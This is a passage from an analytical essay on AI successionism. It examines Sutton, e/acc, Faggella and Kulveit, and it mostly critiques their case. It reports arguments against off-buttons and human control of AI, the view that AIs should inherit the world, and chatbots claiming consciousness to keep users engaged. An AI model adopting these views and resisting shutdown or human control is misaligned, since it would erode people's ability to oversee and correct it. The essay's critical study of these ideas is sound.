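2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

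Sutton called these steps "clear and sure to happen". If each had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The last step is the most doubtful. Intelligence helps explain why people dominate other animals, but it explains much less about why some people dominate others. Top mathematicians, for example, rarely lead countries. Sutton also counts "augmented humans" as possible successors, so someone could accept his whole argument and still expect the successors to be people of some kind.

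This part of his case rests on competition, as Moravec's did, because the first step means nobody can stop everyone else. An enforceable agreement between governments would undermine it.

Sutton welcomes succession for different reasons. He told Patel that the universe had produced stars, then planets, then life, and was now producing designed beings. He called plants, animals and people "replicators", which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. He expected later AIs to come from design alone, because designers understand their products and can change them quickly.

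By this definition, today's AI systems belong at least partly to the earlier age, because companies can copy them perfectly but only partly understand how they work. Design would also not necessarily end the competition Moravec described. Sutton warned that if an AI sends out copies of itself to learn new things and then absorbs what they bring back, the new knowledge might contain viruses or hidden goals that take over the original mind.

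### Slaves, children and off-buttons

Sutton and Moravec disagreed about whether people should control the machines on Earth. In his slides, Sutton warns that "super-intelligent slaves" would become superintelligent adversaries. He wants people to share power with AIs, include them in their "circle of empathy" and lose their "sense of entitlement". Moravec wanted robot companies to stay in bondage without a vote, but to enjoy serving. Sutton defines a slave as someone who works against their will, so Moravec's robots would be slaves in Sutton's sense only if their built-in desires failed. Sutton's warning is therefore mainly a reason to doubt that engineers could make those desires reliable.

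Sutton also compares AIs to children. He asked David A. Price, who wrote an essay on such views for The Wall Street Journal, whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton began by saying there was nothing "sacred about human DNA". Price's essay called people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics", according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*.

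Parents can manage without an off-button for their children because a child starts out weak and grows up among people of similar strength, and the police can arrest a grown-up child. A superintelligent machine might have no equals, and the police might be unable to stop it.

Patel raised another problem with calling the machines our offspring. He pointed out that the Nazis were human, but we would not happily hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over who controls governments and nuclear weapons. He also thought the current situation was "pretty bad", so he was open to change. Patel answered that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have been wise to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks wanted.

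Patel wanted people to give AIs sound values, as they try to do with children. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values, but he agreed about teaching general principles. He added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This important condition is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people cannot refuse something that will happen anyway. Inherited values matter much less to Sutton than they did to Moravec, who expected robots to share ours.

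*What is the future of AI alignment?*, a report by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, describes a friendlier discussion between Sutton and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas. Agüera y Arcas said there were "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed and said he was looking for ways to avoid dominance. But after people reached New Zealand in about 1300, they wiped out every species of moa, a group of giant flightless birds, within roughly two centuries. They hunted the birds for food, without any hostility toward them.

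In *The future of AI*, a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, in February, Sutton (2026) again presented AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe". So we should embrace it with courage and pride, he argued. But we can expect something without welcoming it or being proud of it. For example, the Sun will almost certainly make the Earth uninhabitable one day.

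### Acceleration as a law of physics

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", began online in 2022 as a movement to speed up technology, especially AI. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. He and his co-founder said they had no particular loyalty to biology as the basis of life and intelligence.

They claimed support from physics. In a passage that Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, reprinted in his 2025 essay *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Verdon wrote that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder. He thought people should help this process along. He based the claim partly on a theorem by the physicist Gavin Crooks, which in simplified form is

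*P*(forwards) / *P*(backwards) = e^σ

where σ is the entropy that a process produces, in suitable units. If σ is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. This is why ice melts in a warm room and puddles don't freeze there. But the theorem compares a process with its own reverse, not with every other process that might have happened. A sealed can of petrol may sit in a garage for decades even though burning it would produce far more entropy.

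Even if the universe did favour whatever used the most energy, we would not have to do the same. By that standard, our civilisation would hardly count, because the Sun, which doesn't think or feel anything, gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses.

E/acc treats Moravec's competition as a cosmic principle and drops nearly everything else in his account, including the pension, the laws and the affection between parents and children. Many of its supporters, however, mainly want less regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen publicly supported the movement, but he contradicted the idea of succession in a 2023 manifesto, where he insisted that people will always be the masters of technology.

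The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, make a more modest claim. In a passage that Kulveit also quotes, they say our only choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution ourselves or wait for others to start it. This is close to Moravec's argument about rival nations and has the same weakness, since it leaves out the possibility of agreeing to slow down together.

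### Faggella's conditions

In the abstract of *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec wrote that humanity would have either produced a "worthy successor" or "transformed itself into something quite new", depending on your point of view. He did not say what would make a successor unworthy.

Daniel Faggella, who interviews researchers and policymakers about AI, uses the phrase "worthy successor" as a test for machines that might replace humanity. In a podcast series that includes *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an interview with Sutton, he asks how people should define and create such a successor. His main requirements are that it be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and new kinds of value, a capacity for growth he calls "potentia". He does not want people to build just any powerful machine and hope it turns out well. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026),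 he is open to digital species replacing humanity as we know it but explicitly opposes the torment and destruction of human beings.

These conditions make Faggella's view much more careful than Page's or Verdon's. An unconscious machine that filled the galaxy with factories would fail his test. But a conscious and endlessly inventive being could pass it and still be cruel, as some human rulers have been. Faggella could answer that a far greater mind might know of goods more important than kindness. He has written of a being "above man as man is above rodents", but people poison rodents, so the comparison is not very reassuring about how such a being would treat us.

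Faggella's argument, like de Garis's, rests on the machine's worth. He drops the idea that humans should stay in charge of a protected Earth while machines develop elsewhere. He considers permanent human rule unrealistic. Moravec also expected human rule to end, but he designed some institutions to delay that.

### Would replacing us make the world better?

If Faggella is right that machines could enjoy things far better than anything we know, that is a reason to want such machines to exist, but it doesn't by itself give us a reason to want people gone. A civilisation that used all the sunlight that misses the Earth would give up only 0.00000005% of its energy by leaving the planet to us. Moravec's protected Earth is therefore among the parts of his plan that require the least energy. It might still fail because nobody could defend it, but the machines' greater strength would not show that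 the result was better.

A defender of replacement might say that the same resources could support many more digital lives. *Eigenism* (2026) takes up this argument by imagining a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. If eight billion people each have a happiness of 100, their total is 8 × 10¹¹. If the AIs each have a happiness of only 0.01, their total is 10¹², which is higher. Someone who wants the largest total should prefer the AIs, even though each has hardly any reason to want to stay switched on.

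*Eigenism* answers that individuals carry the most moral weight when they bring something irreplaceable to a community, so a huge crowd of similar minds adds little. It would let the number of AIs grow but restrict their autonomy until they had become part of society. This avoids the strange result, but ordinary people often resemble one another too, and we do not think that a man matters less because he has an identical twin. A sufficiently varied population of machines might also outweigh us on this theory.

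All these totals assume that machines have experiences, and nobody knows whether they do. In a study published in 2025, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 American adults how likely it was that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by certain dates. The median estimate was 25% among researchers and 30% among the public for 2034, and 70% and 60% for 2100.

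While we don't know whether machines would be conscious, it is better to keep humanity and try to find out more, because we could not take the world back from machines that turned out to feel nothing. A defender could reply that we should gamble. If machines would be worth ten times as much as humanity when conscious and nothing otherwise, replacing us would break even at a 10% chance of consciousness. But this calculation ignores the option of deciding later. And if we accept de Garis's trillion trillion as a measure of worth, any chance above one in a trillion trillion would be enough, so we might have to give way to machines that are almost certainly not conscious.

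### Who would have to agree?

Kulveit objects that most people want their children to inherit the future, so force or trickery would be the main ways to bring about succession. He adds that nobody alive today has the right to decide on extinction for everyone who might live later. This objection applies even if the machines would be wonderful, because replacing people would still require their consent.

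Sutton is right that most people have never had much influence, but that does not make their consent unnecessary. He also called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go the way one person wants. One could fairly say the same of people who build superhuman machines without asking anyone.

A better reply is that succession might happen voluntarily. Some people might love an AI companion or an artificial child and decide not to have biological children. If each generation were 70% as large as the last, eight billion people would become about 226 million after ten generations, or roughly 300 years. But people who still wanted children would pass on some of that wish through genes or upbringing, and their families would make up a growing share of the population. A purely voluntary succession might therefore shrink the human population without eliminating it.

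Kulveit accepts that a later, wiser humanity might choose some kind of handover. He thinks successionists often defend this reasonable possibility and then treat it as an argument for the kinds of succession likely to happen soon if nobody stops them. A slow handover that people understand and approve is very different from one in which companies race ahead and everybody else has to accept the result.

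### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit devotes most of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* to why people find machine succession attractive, whether or not it is good. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to be the heroes of their own lives. They may be sad that machines will outdo them, dread extinction and want to be on the winning side of history. They have also learned from the past few centuries that technology usually makes life better. Believing that succession is good lets them stop worrying about these tensions.

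They can draw their justification from older ideas, among which Kulveit lists contempt for humanity, the campaign against speciesism and the belief that history has a direction. He treats Moravec's "mind children" as an example of the idea that AIs are our offspring and should naturally inherit the world. AI systems may add to the effect, because some chatbot personalities keep users' attention by claiming to be conscious and talking about a partnership between humans and machines. Companies counter this by training their systems to seem harmless, and Kulveit does not claim to know which influence is stronger.

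This theory explains the spread of the idea better than its origin. Moravec was already rejoicing in 1978, when his robot took hours to cross a short stretch of ground, so he had little immediate danger to feel guilty about. The theory also doesn't show whether successionism is false. Its opponents may enjoy feeling like heroes too, especially if they think they are saving the human race. Kulveit says he is not trying to refute successionism this way, and puts his arguments against it in an appendix.

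He makes a testable prediction that the tension will be greatest among people close to the development of advanced AI, and will increase as advanced AI approaches. If he is right, support for succession should be higher inside AI companies than among similar computer scientists elsewhere. But people who already liked the idea might be more willing to join such companies. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they took the job.

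### How many people believe it?

There does not seem to be a good direct survey of AI researchers or the public on whether machines should replace humanity. The nearest polls are about safety. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, polled 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. Of these, 64% thought that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. Few respondents can have been eager for machine successors, but the question did not mention succession, and someone might want AI to be safe so that it could take over.

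*Why They Disagree* (2025) sorted speakers' statements about AI risk into chains of reasoning and found 20 optimistic chains about AI as humanity's protector or successor. In six of them, from five speakers, AI saves humanity from threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. In another four, from four speakers, AI carries life from Earth into space. Most people who make such arguments may want a protector but not a successor.

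*Reframing AI Loss of Control* reports that successionist ideas have gradually gained momentum, and warns that an ideology of handing humanity's goals over to AI may soon catch on. One of its examples is Way of the Future, a religion that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded in 2015 to worship a god based on AI. It never became a large movement, and Levandowski closed it a few years later, then announced a revival in 2023.

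Even a few defenders of machine succession could matter. Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises a podcast interview whose guest argues that very few people have the skills to build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs may affect everyone. The guest also finds it troubling that prominent people could not even agree that humans should stay in control.

In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a leading advocate of AI safety, supposed that most of the researchers in his audience thought human control was essential. But he said some people argued that the planet would be better off with intelligent machines and no human beings. "I disagree, we could take a vote on that," he said, though he did not hold one.
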